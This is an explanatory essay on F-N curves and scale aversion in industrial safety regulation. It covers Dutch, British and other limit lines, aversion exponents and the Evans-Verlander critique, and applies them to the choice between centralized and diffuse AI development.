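# Scale aversion in societal risk criteria and the choice between centralized and diffuse AI

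## What is an F-N curve, and what does it have to do with AI?

Scale aversion is the judgment that one accident with many deaths is worse than many accidents with one death each, even when the total number of deaths is the same. Some regulators of hazardous industry have built this judgment into their safety limits, usually as a line on a graph that engineers call an F-N curve. It also bears on the choice between centralized AI, where a few organizations develop and control the most capable systems, and diffuse AI, where many independent organizations and people hold and run them. Suppose diffuse AI caused 100 accidents a year that killed ten people each, and centralized AI caused one accident in a thousand years that killed a million. Both would kill an average of 1,000 people a year. Someone who cares only about that average would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, but someone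 averse to scale would have a strong reason to prefer diffuse AI.

Those numbers are invented, and it is unclear whether either arrangement would fail in that pattern. Safety engineers have used F-N curves for decades, but nobody appears to have published an F-N analysis of the choice between centralized and diffuse AI.

### Individual risk, expected deaths and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of dying from a hazardous activity. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* (2009) favors measuring it by location, as the chance that a person who stood unprotected at a given spot all year would die in an accident at the plant nearby. This figure would be the same whether the spot were an empty field or a football stadium. Limiting it keeps any one person from bearing an outsized share of the danger, but it doesn't show how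 many people might die together.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the term "societal risk" only for concern about many deaths in a single event. HSE treats it as part of a wider class of "societal concerns" about hazards such as nuclear power and rail travel, where an accident could also make the public lose trust in the responsible institutions.

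A textbook example in Delft University of Technology's *Safety Standards* shows part of the difference. Each car of one model has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, one person dies per century on average. If it sells 10 million, 100 people die per year, although no driver's risk has changed. This illustrates total harm, but those 100 people die one at a time, so a regulator who worries about large single accidents needs an example in which many people die at once.

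Suppose each of the 1,000 people in a town has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of being killed by a chemical plant. Expected deaths, the average number per year, equal the number of people multiplied by their average individual risk, a relation that NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives for workplaces. The town's expected deaths are therefore 0.01 a year. Individual risk and expected deaths are the same whether the plant kills one resident at random once a century or the whole town once in 100,000 years. Many people use "risk" to mean expected deaths alone, one of several senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and they would call the two plants equally risky.

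### Building the curve

An F-N curve separates them. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more. Imagine an installation with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Large | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |

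An installation with an accident frequency of 0.001 a year will have one accident every 1,000 years on average, but an accident could happen in any year, including the first. A group of 1,000 identical installations would average one accident a year.

Only the large accident kills 100 or more people, so F(100) = 0.001. The medium and large accidents both kill ten or more, so F(10) = 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. All three kill at least one person, so F(1) = 0.111. The curve is flat between these points. For example, F(50) equals F(100) because no accident on the list kills between 50 and 99 people. The curve is a staircase that descends to the right, with one step for each accident, and it drops to zero beyond 100 deaths.

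The expected deaths are still in the graph. Add up F(n) for every whole number n. F is 0.111 at n = 1, then 0.011 at each of the nine values from 2 to 10, then 0.001 at each of the ninety values from 11 to 100:

0.111 + (9 × 0.011) + (90 × 0.001) = 0.111 + 0.099 + 0.090 = 0.3

That matches the last column of the table. The sum works because an accident that kills 100 people adds its frequency to each of F(1) through F(100), once for every death.

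TU Delft's *Risk Curve* states the same fact geometrically, with the expected deaths equal to the area under the curve. This holds only on ordinary axes, and most F-N graphs have logarithmic ones, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On such a graph, the stretch from 10 to 100 deaths looks as wide as the stretch from 1 to 10, though it covers ten times as many deaths, so readers can't judge the expected deaths by eye.

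Conventions differ slightly. The Danish agency, for example, counts accidents with more than N deaths, which shifts each step of the curve by one death. Analysts also draw such curves with money lost instead of deaths on the horizontal axis, which might suit many AI failures better.

### Limit lines and scale aversion

The curve describes a hazard without judging it. To judge it, a regulator draws a second line on the graph and requires the curve to stay below it. The usual formula is

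F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C is the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate for accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the slope, which sets how steeply the line falls. With a slope of 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. The product of F and N is then the same all along the line, and by convention engineers call it neutral. With a slope of 2, an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. Any slope above 1, as the Danish Environmental Protection Agency puts it, places stricter requirements on larger accidents.

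Here is the imaginary installation against two such lines, both with C set at 0.2 for illustration:

| Deaths (N) | The installation's F(N) | Limit with slope 1 | Limit with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |

The installation passes the first test at every number of deaths. It fails the second by a factor of more than five at ten deaths and by a factor of fifty at 100 deaths. The installation is the same in both columns, and it kills an average of 0.3 people a year. Actual slopes vary from country to country, and the Dutch line for chemical plants has a slope of 2.

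A steep limit line is the usual way to write scale aversion into a rule, but the preference can be defined without a graph. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call it catastrophe aversion. They compare distributions of deaths that have the same average and differ only in spread. Someone who prefers the less spread-out distribution is catastrophe averse, someone who prefers the more spread-out one is catastrophe accepting, and someone who has no preference is neutral. The definition applies even when few people die, as in a choice between one crash that kills two people and two crashes that kill one each.

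### Centralized and diffuse AI

AI is centralized when one or a few organizations develop and control the most capable systems, and diffuse when many independent organizations or people hold and run capable systems. The difference is a matter of degree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint project of the United States and its allies that would reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers the extreme case, in which the US government brings all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that rivals humans in every cognitive domain) into a single project under its direct control.

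The labels "centralized" and "diffuse" each cover several things that can vary separately. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026), an article on AI and blockchain, defines AI's centralization as a concentration of development, access and control. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found four goals behind calls to "democratise" AI: wider use, wider development, wider sharing of profits and wider say in governance. They warn that these can conflict. Profits matter least for a question about accidents, which leaves three layers. Development is building and training a model. Control is the power to change, restrict or withdraw it afterwards. Deployment is where the model runs and who uses it.

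A company that trains a model and sells access to it over the internet concentrates development and control but spreads deployment, often very widely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes the users as leasing access from an owner who keeps control. A government project could work similarly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.

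Open-weight models split the layers differently. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves, and an open-weight release lets anyone download them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model on its own servers: monitor how people use it, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards, or shut the model down. The developer loses these powers over a downloaded copy, and whoever runs the copy gains them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that firms that adopt open weights gain control over version changes and take on deployment and maintenance themselves. But development may stay as concentrated as before. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if the training data are secret and only the developer has enough computing power, the release gives people the model but not the ability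 to produce it.

The location of the hardware is a poor guide to how centralized AI development is. Leading companies may soon spread a training run over distant sites to get around limits on energy supply, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) predicts that this will reinforce their dominance. Development becomes more diffuse only when outsiders contribute their own chips and share in the resulting model.

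| Arrangement | Development | Control | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government project, for internal use only | Concentrated | Concentrated | Concentrated |
| Company model with access over the internet | Concentrated | Concentrated | Spread |
| Large company's open-weight model | Concentrated | Spread | Spread |
| Model that many contributors train, each keeping a copy | Spread | Spread | Spread |

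By the definitions above, the government project and the company's hosted model are centralized AI, and the other two are diffuse. An open-weight model from one very large company counts as diffuse because the people who download it hold and run it. The layers matter to an F-N curve because the size of an accident depends on how many systems fail together. Two hospitals might run copies of one model under separate management and share a flaw from its training, or they might use different models through one provider and lose both when the provider goes down.

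### A value judgment and a probability estimate

The frequencies in an F-N curve are factual estimates, and they can be badly wrong. The Danish agency reports that separate teams' estimates for rare accidents often differ by a factor of 100 because the teams use different data. Better data would narrow that gap, but no amount of accident data could show how much worse it is for 100 people to die at once than separately.

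An example from the economist Thomas Schelling, which Rheinberger and Treich quote, illustrates this. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One is defective and sure to crash, but nobody knows which. If each person takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise nobody does. Either way, each person's risk is one in four and the expected number of deaths is one. Schelling thought the family should fly together, since that almost removes the prospect of bereavement. The US President and Vice President travel separately so that no single crash can kill both, but neither choice rests on a mistake about the odds.

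Limit lines can make the value judgment hard to see. In an example from TU Delft, the designers of a petrochemical storage site in Tokyo Bay had to persuade a regulator that it was safe enough. They plotted its calculated risk beside the calculated risks of engineering works already in use around the world. They assumed that society accepts the danger of what it has already built, which is a judgment about what people ought to put up with, or at least about what they do put up with. A Danish study from 1989 gave two reasons for a slope of 2. The slope matched the pattern of accidents that analysts observed, and it allowed for the extra burden that large accidents place on a community, but only the second reason supports scale aversion.

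Work on AI risk draws a similar distinction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists criteria for measuring a risk separately from criteria for deciding whether it is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that regulators set the acceptable level through democratically legitimate processes, and that this level eventually be expressed as probability multiplied by severity. If severity is the number of deaths, that product is neutral about scale. It is 1,000 deaths a year for both arrangements at the start of this section, so a society that thought one of them worse would have to measure severity differently.

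People may fear an AI catastrophe because they think it is likely or because they are averse to large accidents. Someone who thinks a million-death accident is ten times likelier than the official estimate disagrees with the estimated F-N curve, but may be neutral about scale. Someone who accepts the estimate but would still prefer a thousand accidents with a thousand deaths each to a single accident with a million deaths is scale averse. A regulator who raises the estimated frequency out of caution and then steepens the limit line for the same reason counts one worry twice. Two people with the same scale aversion can disagree about whether to centralize AI if one expects the largest accidents to come from a central developer and the other expects them to come from a flaw in a million independently run copies.

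## How do safety regulators penalize large accidents?

Real limit lines are much stricter than the two invented ones above, which allowed a fatal accident every five years. The Dutch line for chemical plants allows one every 1,000 years, and the imaginary installation would exceed it at every number of deaths up to 100.

A limit line has a slope, α, and a base point, C, at one death. TU Delft adds a third part, a cut-off, where the line ends. If the regulator sets a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, a plant that could kill more people is unacceptable, however unlikely the accident. The regulator can also set a cut-off for frequency and ignore accidents rarer than, say, one in 100 million years.

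A cut-off at a number of deaths is the harshest scale aversion that a limit line can contain, and the line's slope does not show it. Frequency cut-offs have the opposite effect, because they exclude the rarest and often the largest accidents from the analysis. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency notes that Dutch guidelines for risk analysts set one at 10⁻⁸ a year. The Dutch limit line falls to that frequency at about 316 deaths, so for larger accidents the limit is lower than the frequency of any release that analysts have to consider.

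### Five limits compared

Britain has a point rather than a line. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Anyone who wants a limit for ten deaths, or for 500, has to choose a slope. HSE chose 1 in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn. (COMAH stands for the Control of Major Accident Hazards regulations, and ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable".)

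The Dutch and Flemish lines both have a slope of 2. For accidents with ten or more deaths, the Danish agency gives the Dutch limit as 10⁻⁵ a year and the Flemish limit as 10⁻⁴. *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), the agency's own study, proposes a line for Denmark that matches the Dutch one. Hong Kong's planning guidelines use a slope of 1 with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths.

| Place | Limit line | Limit for 10 or more deaths | Limit for 100 or more deaths |
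|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| Denmark (2009 proposal) | 0.001/N² | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 10 million years |
| Flanders | 0.01/N² | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| Hong Kong | 0.001/N, up to 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |
| United Kingdom (slope 1 through HSE's point) | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

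The British limit is ten times as lenient as the Dutch limit at one death and a thousand times as lenient at 100 deaths. The slope also affects how much total harm a plant may do. If a plant's F-N curve runs exactly along the limit from one death to 1,000, adding up F(n) as before gives 0.075 expected deaths a year on the British line and 0.0016 on the Dutch line, a ratio of about 45. The base point accounts for a factor of ten, and the steeper Dutch slope accounts for the rest.

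The lines also differed in legal force, and the stricter Dutch line was in some ways less binding. HSE treats its point as the edge of an unacceptable region, where it would in principle rule out an activity whatever the benefits. Below the point, operators still have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dutch authorities used their line as a reference value. They could approve a plant above or below it, but had to give reasons either way. HSE also calls its figures guidelines to apply with common sense, and warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush.

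A criterion line also means little without a fixed way of calculating the curve. Since January 2008, Dutch plants have had to use a particular software package with standard failure rates, because the government valued comparable results over absolute accuracy. The Danish agency points out that this gives a plant with extra safety equipment the same score as one without it. German regulators avoided the problem by choosing reference accidents and requiring safe distances from them, without estimating frequencies.

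France grouped accidents into classes of frequency and severity, each a factor of ten apart. Over much of that grid, an accident one class more severe had to be two classes less frequent. This is equivalent to a criterion line with a slope of 2, although France did not draw one.

### Where the steep lines came from

Limits of this kind began in nuclear engineering. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, plotted the frequency of reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release. He separated acceptable from unacceptable combinations with a line steeper than a neutral one, with a slope of about 1.5. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal (2014) credits Farmer with introducing a form of risk aversion along with the diagram. Momal thinks this approach suits hazards like nuclear power, where engineers can make an accident less likely but can't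 do much to make it less severe.

The US reactor safety study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen led for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, put deaths on the horizontal axis. It compared the estimated curve for 100 reactors with curves for air crashes, fires, dam failures and natural disasters. It set no limit and left open how much risk from reactors people should accept.

Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed British nuclear reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish an account of what risks were tolerable. Some experts objected that the numbers were too uncertain for the public to grasp, or that most people would rather not know. HSE disagreed and published the account.

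HSE's point for 50 deaths came instead from the chemical industry at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE turned that judgment into a number, which a government advisory committee on dangerous substances later endorsed for the transport of hazardous goods. Britain's criterion is therefore based on what one government accepted at one place. That may be a reasonable precedent, but it doesn't show how much worse it is for 50 people to die in one accident than in separate ones.

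Regulators have given reasons for choosing steep slopes. TU Delft says public aversion to large numbers of deaths motivated the slope of 2. The Danish agency prefers two reasons it considers objective. A major accident can overwhelm the emergency services, so that victims who would have survived a smaller accident die. It can also kill so many people from one neighborhood or workplace that those left can't cope as they would with ordinary losses.

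Neither reason yields a particular number, and the agency admits that no specific argument supports a slope of 2. Its reasons better support a slope that changes with the number of deaths. The slope could be 1 up to about three to five deaths, which ordinary emergency services can handle, and could steepen above 500 to 1,000, where no emergency service could cope. The agency thought such changes would rarely alter a decision, because Danish plants that exceed the limit typically do so in the middle of their curves. It kept the slope of 2 and described European practice as converging on it, but it also reported that, of the countries it reviewed, only the Netherlands and Flanders had numerical limits on societal risk.

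### Britain tries an aversion exponent

Scale aversion can also enter before anyone draws a limit, in the score that analysts give to each accident. An analyst who is averse to scale can raise each accident's deaths to a power γ, the aversion exponent, before multiplying by its frequency and adding up:

Score = Σ f(n) × n^γ

Here f(n) is the frequency of accidents that kill exactly n people. With γ = 1, the score equals expected deaths. HSE used γ = 1.4 in a screening tool called ARICOMAH, so an accident with ten deaths counted as much as about 25 accidents with one death each, an accident with 100 deaths as much as about 631, and one with 1,000 deaths as much as about 15,800.

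HSE wanted a shortcut because a full curve for one chlorine plant required 51 accident scenarios (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004, *QuickFN*). Its shortcut, ARICOMAH, needed only the frequency of the worst case and the number of people it would harm, and filled in the rest of the curve by assuming a slope of 1. Fowler and colleagues found that ARICOMAH overestimated the frequency of the worst case at sites where a large accident would spread in one direction, as a gas cloud does. HSE accepted this because it used the tool only to rank sites and decide which needed a closer look.

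In the withdrawn guidance, HSE put the upper boundary of the tolerable region at about 500,000 on the averse measure, or 75,000 on the expected-deaths measure. These figures seem to be in millionths per year, because a plant whose risk followed the British line up to 1,000 deaths would score about 520,000 with an exponent of 1.4 and 75,000 with an exponent of 1.

For planning decisions about new buildings, HSE used a measure even more averse to large accidents, the scaled risk integral. It replaced the number of people, n, with ½(n + n²). Vince (2011) calculates in *Societal Risk Criteria in Land Use Planning* that an accident killing 50 people therefore counted as much as 1,275 separate deaths. With ARICOMAH's exponent, it would have counted as much as 239. The only justification Vince could find for the formula was an observation that others used weights in the same range.

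Vince, a safety consultant, tests the measure on an imaginary nursing home with 100 residents on one hectare of land. The residents have a 0.3 in a million chance each year of receiving a dangerous dose from a nearby plant. The formula counts vulnerable people double, so the home scores 6,030, and HSE would advise against building anything that scores over 2,500. A dangerous dose kills about 1% of those who receive it, so the accident would kill about one resident on average. Yet on Vince's reading of HSE's 2001 criteria, an accident that kills 50 people and has a yearly chance of 2 in a million would be broadly acceptable, although it causes more than 300 times as many expected deaths per year. Vince concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because HSE used the 2001 criteria to regulate plants and the formula to advise on what to build near them.

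### Why HSE turned against it

A public consultation in 2007 led HSE to review this approach. O'Donnell (2009), writing from inside the agency, reports the results in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, a paper for an Institution of Chemical Engineers symposium. One literature review found little evidence that society is averse to accidents with many deaths as such. People seemed to react to dread, to blame, and to what they inferred from an accident about future dangers. A consultancy's report for HSE found some support for considering scale in the overall decision, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

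If analysts report plain expected deaths or a plain F-N curve, a regulator can see what the plant is likely to do and then decide how much extra weight a large accident deserves. If the score already includes that weight, the regulator can't tell from the score alone whether a high number reflects a dangerous plant or a large exponent. O'Donnell also mentions "salami slicing", which means splitting a project into smaller applications that have a lower total score. Suppose a developer plans homes for 100 people, and an accident would kill them all. With an exponent of 1.4, the accident counts as 631. If the developer submits ten applications for ten people each, and officials assess each one alone, the scores add up to only 251.

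HSE's guidance to inspectors then made expected deaths the preferred measure because research had questioned explicit mathematical scale aversion. Vince reports that by 2010 HSE had a published policy of not using explicit scale aversion.

Vince doubts that HSE removed the aversion to large accidents, because a slope of 1 applies to accidents with N *or more* deaths. A plant that runs along such a line can have an accident with exactly 50 deaths only about one eighty-fifth as often as one with exactly five, although neutrality about expected deaths would seem to require only one tenth as often. But if we group accidents as "about 10", "about 100" and "about 1,000" deaths, the frequencies fall by roughly a factor of ten each time. That grouping seems the fairer comparison, since there are ten times as many exact numbers near 50 as near five. An official report had already said in 1991 that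 the slope included some risk aversion, while conceding that this was a matter of judgment. It also called the Dutch system "extreme".

### The Dutch flood committee's national rule

All these limits apply to one site at a time, so a country could enforce them everywhere and still see its total risk grow with each new plant. The Dutch Technical Advisory Committee for Water Defences began with the whole country instead. TU Delft gives its rule as

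E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ β × 100

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from an activity nationwide. σ(N) is the standard deviation, or how much the yearly toll varies around that average. The committee set k, the weight on σ(N), at 3. The policy factor β reflects how freely people take the risk and how much they gain from it. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding, and 0.01 for living near a factory.

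Scale aversion enters through σ. If a site has a probability p each year of an accident that kills exactly N people, then

E = pN and σ = N√(p(1 − p))

A site with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing one person has the same expected deaths, 0.01 a year, as a site with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so E + 3σ is about 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. The 2024 version of TU Delft's textbook leaves the square off N in the formula for the variance, which should be σ² = N²p(1 − p). That error makes σ about 0.1 for both sites, so E + 3σ no longer penalizes the larger accident.

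In 1998 the Delft engineer J. K. Vrijling and colleagues turned the national rule into a limit for each site. Suppose a country has N_A identical sites that fail independently. Their variances add up, so the national standard deviation is N√(N_A × p(1 − p)). If accidents are rare, 1 − p is almost 1, and E is small beside kσ. Dropping E leaves

kN√(N_A × p) ≤ β × 100

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

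p ≤ C/N², where C = (β × 100 / (k√N_A))²

This is a limit line with a slope of 2. The slope follows from using the standard deviation, which rises in proportion to N but only with the square root of p, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times less likely. The committee called k its risk aversion index, but changing k moves the line up or down without changing its slope.

With β = 0.03, N_A = 1,000 and k = 3, the numerator is 3 and the denominator is 3 × 31.6 = 94.9. Squaring their ratio, 0.0316, gives 0.001, the base point of the Dutch line for chemical plants. The simplification is fairly accurate. For plants on that line whose accidents each kill ten people, E + 3σ would be 3.1, against an allowance of 3. The simplification is poor for accidents that kill one person, where the sum is 4.

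The match with the existing line depends on setting β to 0.03, which isn't one of the committee's listed values. The committee's value for factories, 0.01, would give a line nine times stricter. The formula therefore shows only that the Dutch line is compatible with the committee's reasoning for a suitable choice of β.

Whether the sites fail independently matters more. Suppose, as an extreme case of common-cause failure, that all 1,000 plants shared a flaw that made them fail together. The standard deviation would then grow with N_A instead of √N_A, and C would fall from one in a thousand to one in a million. The same national rule would require each plant to be a thousand times safer, even though failing together wouldn't change the expected number of deaths.

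For flooding, TU Delft gives an example with about 100 dike rings, which are areas that dikes or high ground protect. Taking β as 0.1 gives C = 0.11, over a hundred times the figure for a chemical plant. The example also limits individual risk by allowing a flood at most once in 10,000 years. The societal limit is stricter than this only for dike rings where a flood would kill more than about 33 people. New Dutch standards, in force since 2017, set tolerable probabilities of failure for the country's main flood defences, based on a risk assessment.

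### What is in force now

Dutch national rules no longer provide the best-known steep line, 0.001/N², as a reference value. The Environment and Planning Act replaced the earlier rules on hazardous sites on 1 January 2024. Authorities must now take group risk, the Dutch name for societal risk, into account when they allow building in "attention areas", the zones around a site where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could harm people indoors. A local authority can still adopt the 0.001/N² line as its own policy.

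Flemish officials have also questioned their criteria. In *Can the Theory of Risk Evaluation and Management Be Applied to Land-Use Safety Planning?*, Schaerlaekens (2025) warns against forcing one standard on every kind of hazard for the sake of consistency, and thinks a criterion may not apply to some hazards at all. The example is a dispute over whether the Dutch F-N criteria for industrial plants should apply to people living around Schiphol airport.

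Britain's only published national limit on societal risk from major industrial sites still appears to be HSE's, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident causing 50 deaths. The limit has had little direct force. According to O'Donnell, about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded it. Under the withdrawn guidance, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and it asked operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. For new housing near a plant, HSE's 2001 criteria rely first on individual risk. HSE advises against significant developments where that risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, and considers the number of residents where it is between 1 and 10 in a million.

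Other safety bodies do not apply scale aversion. Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board gives each death the same value when it weighs the cost of a safety measure, whether people die together or separately. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals limit the average risk to individuals living near a reactor and contain no F-N line. A reactor near a city can therefore meet the same goals as one near a village, even though its worst accident could kill many more people.

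## Do F-N limit lines give consistent verdicts?

Countries set limit lines at different heights and slopes, but they use the same test. A plant's F-N curve must not cross the line at any number of deaths. Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that this test is inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Their objection applies equally to a neutral line with a slope of 1, so it isn't an objection to scale aversion.

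### Only one point on the curve counts

At each number of deaths n, divide the plant's frequency F(n) by the limit C(n). The plant passes if no ratio is above 1, so the verdict depends entirely on the largest one:

v = the maximum, over all n, of F(n) / C(n)

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, call v the intolerability measure. If v is 1, the installation's curve just touches the line. If v is 50, the regulator would have to raise the whole line fifty-fold before the installation passed. The imaginary installation with three possible accidents has a v of about 0.56 against the line with a slope of 1, and 50 against the line with a slope of 2.

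A regulator who chose between designs in this way would pick the one whose largest ratio is smallest, which is a minimax rule. The largest ratio doesn't have to come from the largest accident. For example, on the line with a slope of 1, the imaginary installation comes closest to its limit at one death.

The rest of the curve makes no difference, and a lot can be hidden there. Take the line F = 1/n, which is far too lenient for a real plant but makes the arithmetic easy. Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which kills 100 people and happens once a century on average. Its F(100) is 0.01, exactly the limit, so v is 1. It kills an average of one person a year. Plant B's curve runs along the line all the way from one death to 1,000, so its v is also 1. Its expected deaths are the sum of F(n):

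1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5 a year

Both plants are "just tolerable", although one kills 7.5 times as many people as the other. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj finds the same ratio with a line a hundred times lower and concludes that engineers shouldn't use such lines to evaluate risk.

The rule can also fail a plant with fewer expected deaths and pass one with more. If Plant A's accident happened 0.011 times a year instead of 0.01, Plant A would fail and Plant B would still pass, with almost seven times as many expected deaths. Plant A's operator could then get approval through a modification that brings the large accident back to 0.01 a year but adds 0.9 accidents a year that kill one person each. Expected deaths would rise from 1.1 to 1.9 a year, but the curve would be within the limit everywhere. A regulator with very strong scale aversion might welcome that trade, but a slope of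 1 is supposed to be neutral about scale.

### Two plants, separately and together

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. If a regulator finds each of two plants just tolerable, the two considered as a single system should also be just tolerable, because the same accidents threaten the same people. For the same reason, two intolerable plants should not become tolerable when someone describes them as one. The limit for the pair should be the sum of the separate limits, because a regulator who accepts a certain frequency of accidents from each plant has accepted the total from both.

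In Evans and Høj's example, one plant has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill ten people, and another has 0.01 a year that each kill 100. Each plant has the limit 1/n, so the pair has the limit 2/n.

| | F(10) | Limit | Ratio | F(100) | Limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-death plant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hundred-death plant | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

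Each plant alone has a v of 1, but the pair has a v of 0.55. Each plant reaches its limit at one number of deaths and leaves most of it unused at the other, so pooling lets each plant's unused allowance cover the other plant's accidents.

That is enough to reverse a verdict. If both kinds of accident were 1.5 times as frequent, each plant would fail on its own with a v of 1.5, but the same two plants would pass with a v of about 0.83 if the regulator grouped them.

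The regulator cannot avoid this with a general rule for combining the lines alone, because the right combined line depends on the shapes of the curves. The line 1.1/n would give this pair a v of exactly 1, but two copies of the ten-death plant would together have 0.2 accidents a year at ten deaths and would need the line 2/n. If the regulator kept 1/n for the pair, two plants that are tolerable separately would be intolerable together, because 0.11 is more than 0.1. An operator could then gain by putting them on separate sites, as an AI developer might by dividing one system into many units.

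### Adding up instead of looking for the worst point

Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. With an aversion exponent γ, expected disutility is the score Σ f(n) × n^γ from HSE's ARICOMAH tool. The regulator can pick the design with the lowest score or set a threshold that no plant may exceed. Rheinberger and Treich mention a proposal to multiply the weighted deaths by the money value of preventing one death, so that the score can be used directly in a cost-benefit analysis.

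Every accident now adds to a plant's score. With γ = 1, Plant A scores 1 and Plant B scores 7.5. Scores also add when a regulator pools plants. With γ = 1, the ten-death and hundred-death plants score 1 each and 2 together. With γ = 1.4, they score about 2.5 and 6.3 separately and 8.8 together. For any exponent, if each plant is exactly at its own threshold, the pair is at the sum of the thresholds.

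But scores add up over accidents, not over victims, so an exponent above 1 still leaves room for the "salami slicing" that worried HSE.

Høj treats a slope of 2 and an exponent of 2 as the same thing, and they are equivalent for a plant with only one possible accident. Along the line f = C/n^α, the product f × n^α is always C, so every such accident on the line gets the same score when γ equals α.

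Høj gives an example of how extreme a steep slope can be. If preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, an exponent of 2 values each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people at 7 billion francs, and the whole accident at 7 trillion. The world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion. An exponent of 2 gives such an accident about 63 times the weight that HSE's exponent of 1.4 does. Høj would rather have analysts estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly than hide them in a slope.

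The equivalence no longer holds when a plant can have accidents of several sizes. Suppose a plant's accidents always kill ten people and happen 11 times per million years. The Dutch line, 0.001/n², allows ten such accidents per million years, so the plant fails. If instead half of its accidents kill nine people and half kill eleven, the average death toll is unchanged, but the tolls vary more.

| Deaths | Accidents with at least this many deaths, per million years | Limit |
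|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 12.3 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

This version passes, but with an exponent of 2 it scores higher than the other version, at 1,111 per million years against 1,100. Any exponent above 1 would rank the two versions in the same order, as would Rheinberger and Treich's definition of catastrophe aversion, under which the less spread-out distribution is preferred. A slope of 2 is therefore not equivalent to an exponent of 2, and even a steep line doesn't reliably give scale-averse verdicts. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a catastrophe-averse person cares about the chances of the second-worst and third-worst outcomes as well as the worst. A test that keeps only one ratio cannot account for all of these chances.

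### What if nobody knows the frequencies?

To calculate expected disutility, an analyst needs a frequency for every size of accident. Records may provide these frequencies for small accidents, but there may be no records of the largest. Rheinberger and Treich report that the risk analyst Tim Bedford thinks it is a mistake to use frequencies in place of probabilities for very rare events.

The higher the exponent γ, the more a plant's score depends on the estimated frequency of rare, large accidents, which is the number analysts know least about. For example, a hypothetical plant might have one accident a year that kills one person, and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. With γ = 1.4, it scores about 1.2. If the large accident is actually a hundred times more likely than estimated, which is a common gap between separate teams' estimates for rare accidents, the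 score is about 16.8. With γ = 1, the same error raises the score only from 1.01 to 2.

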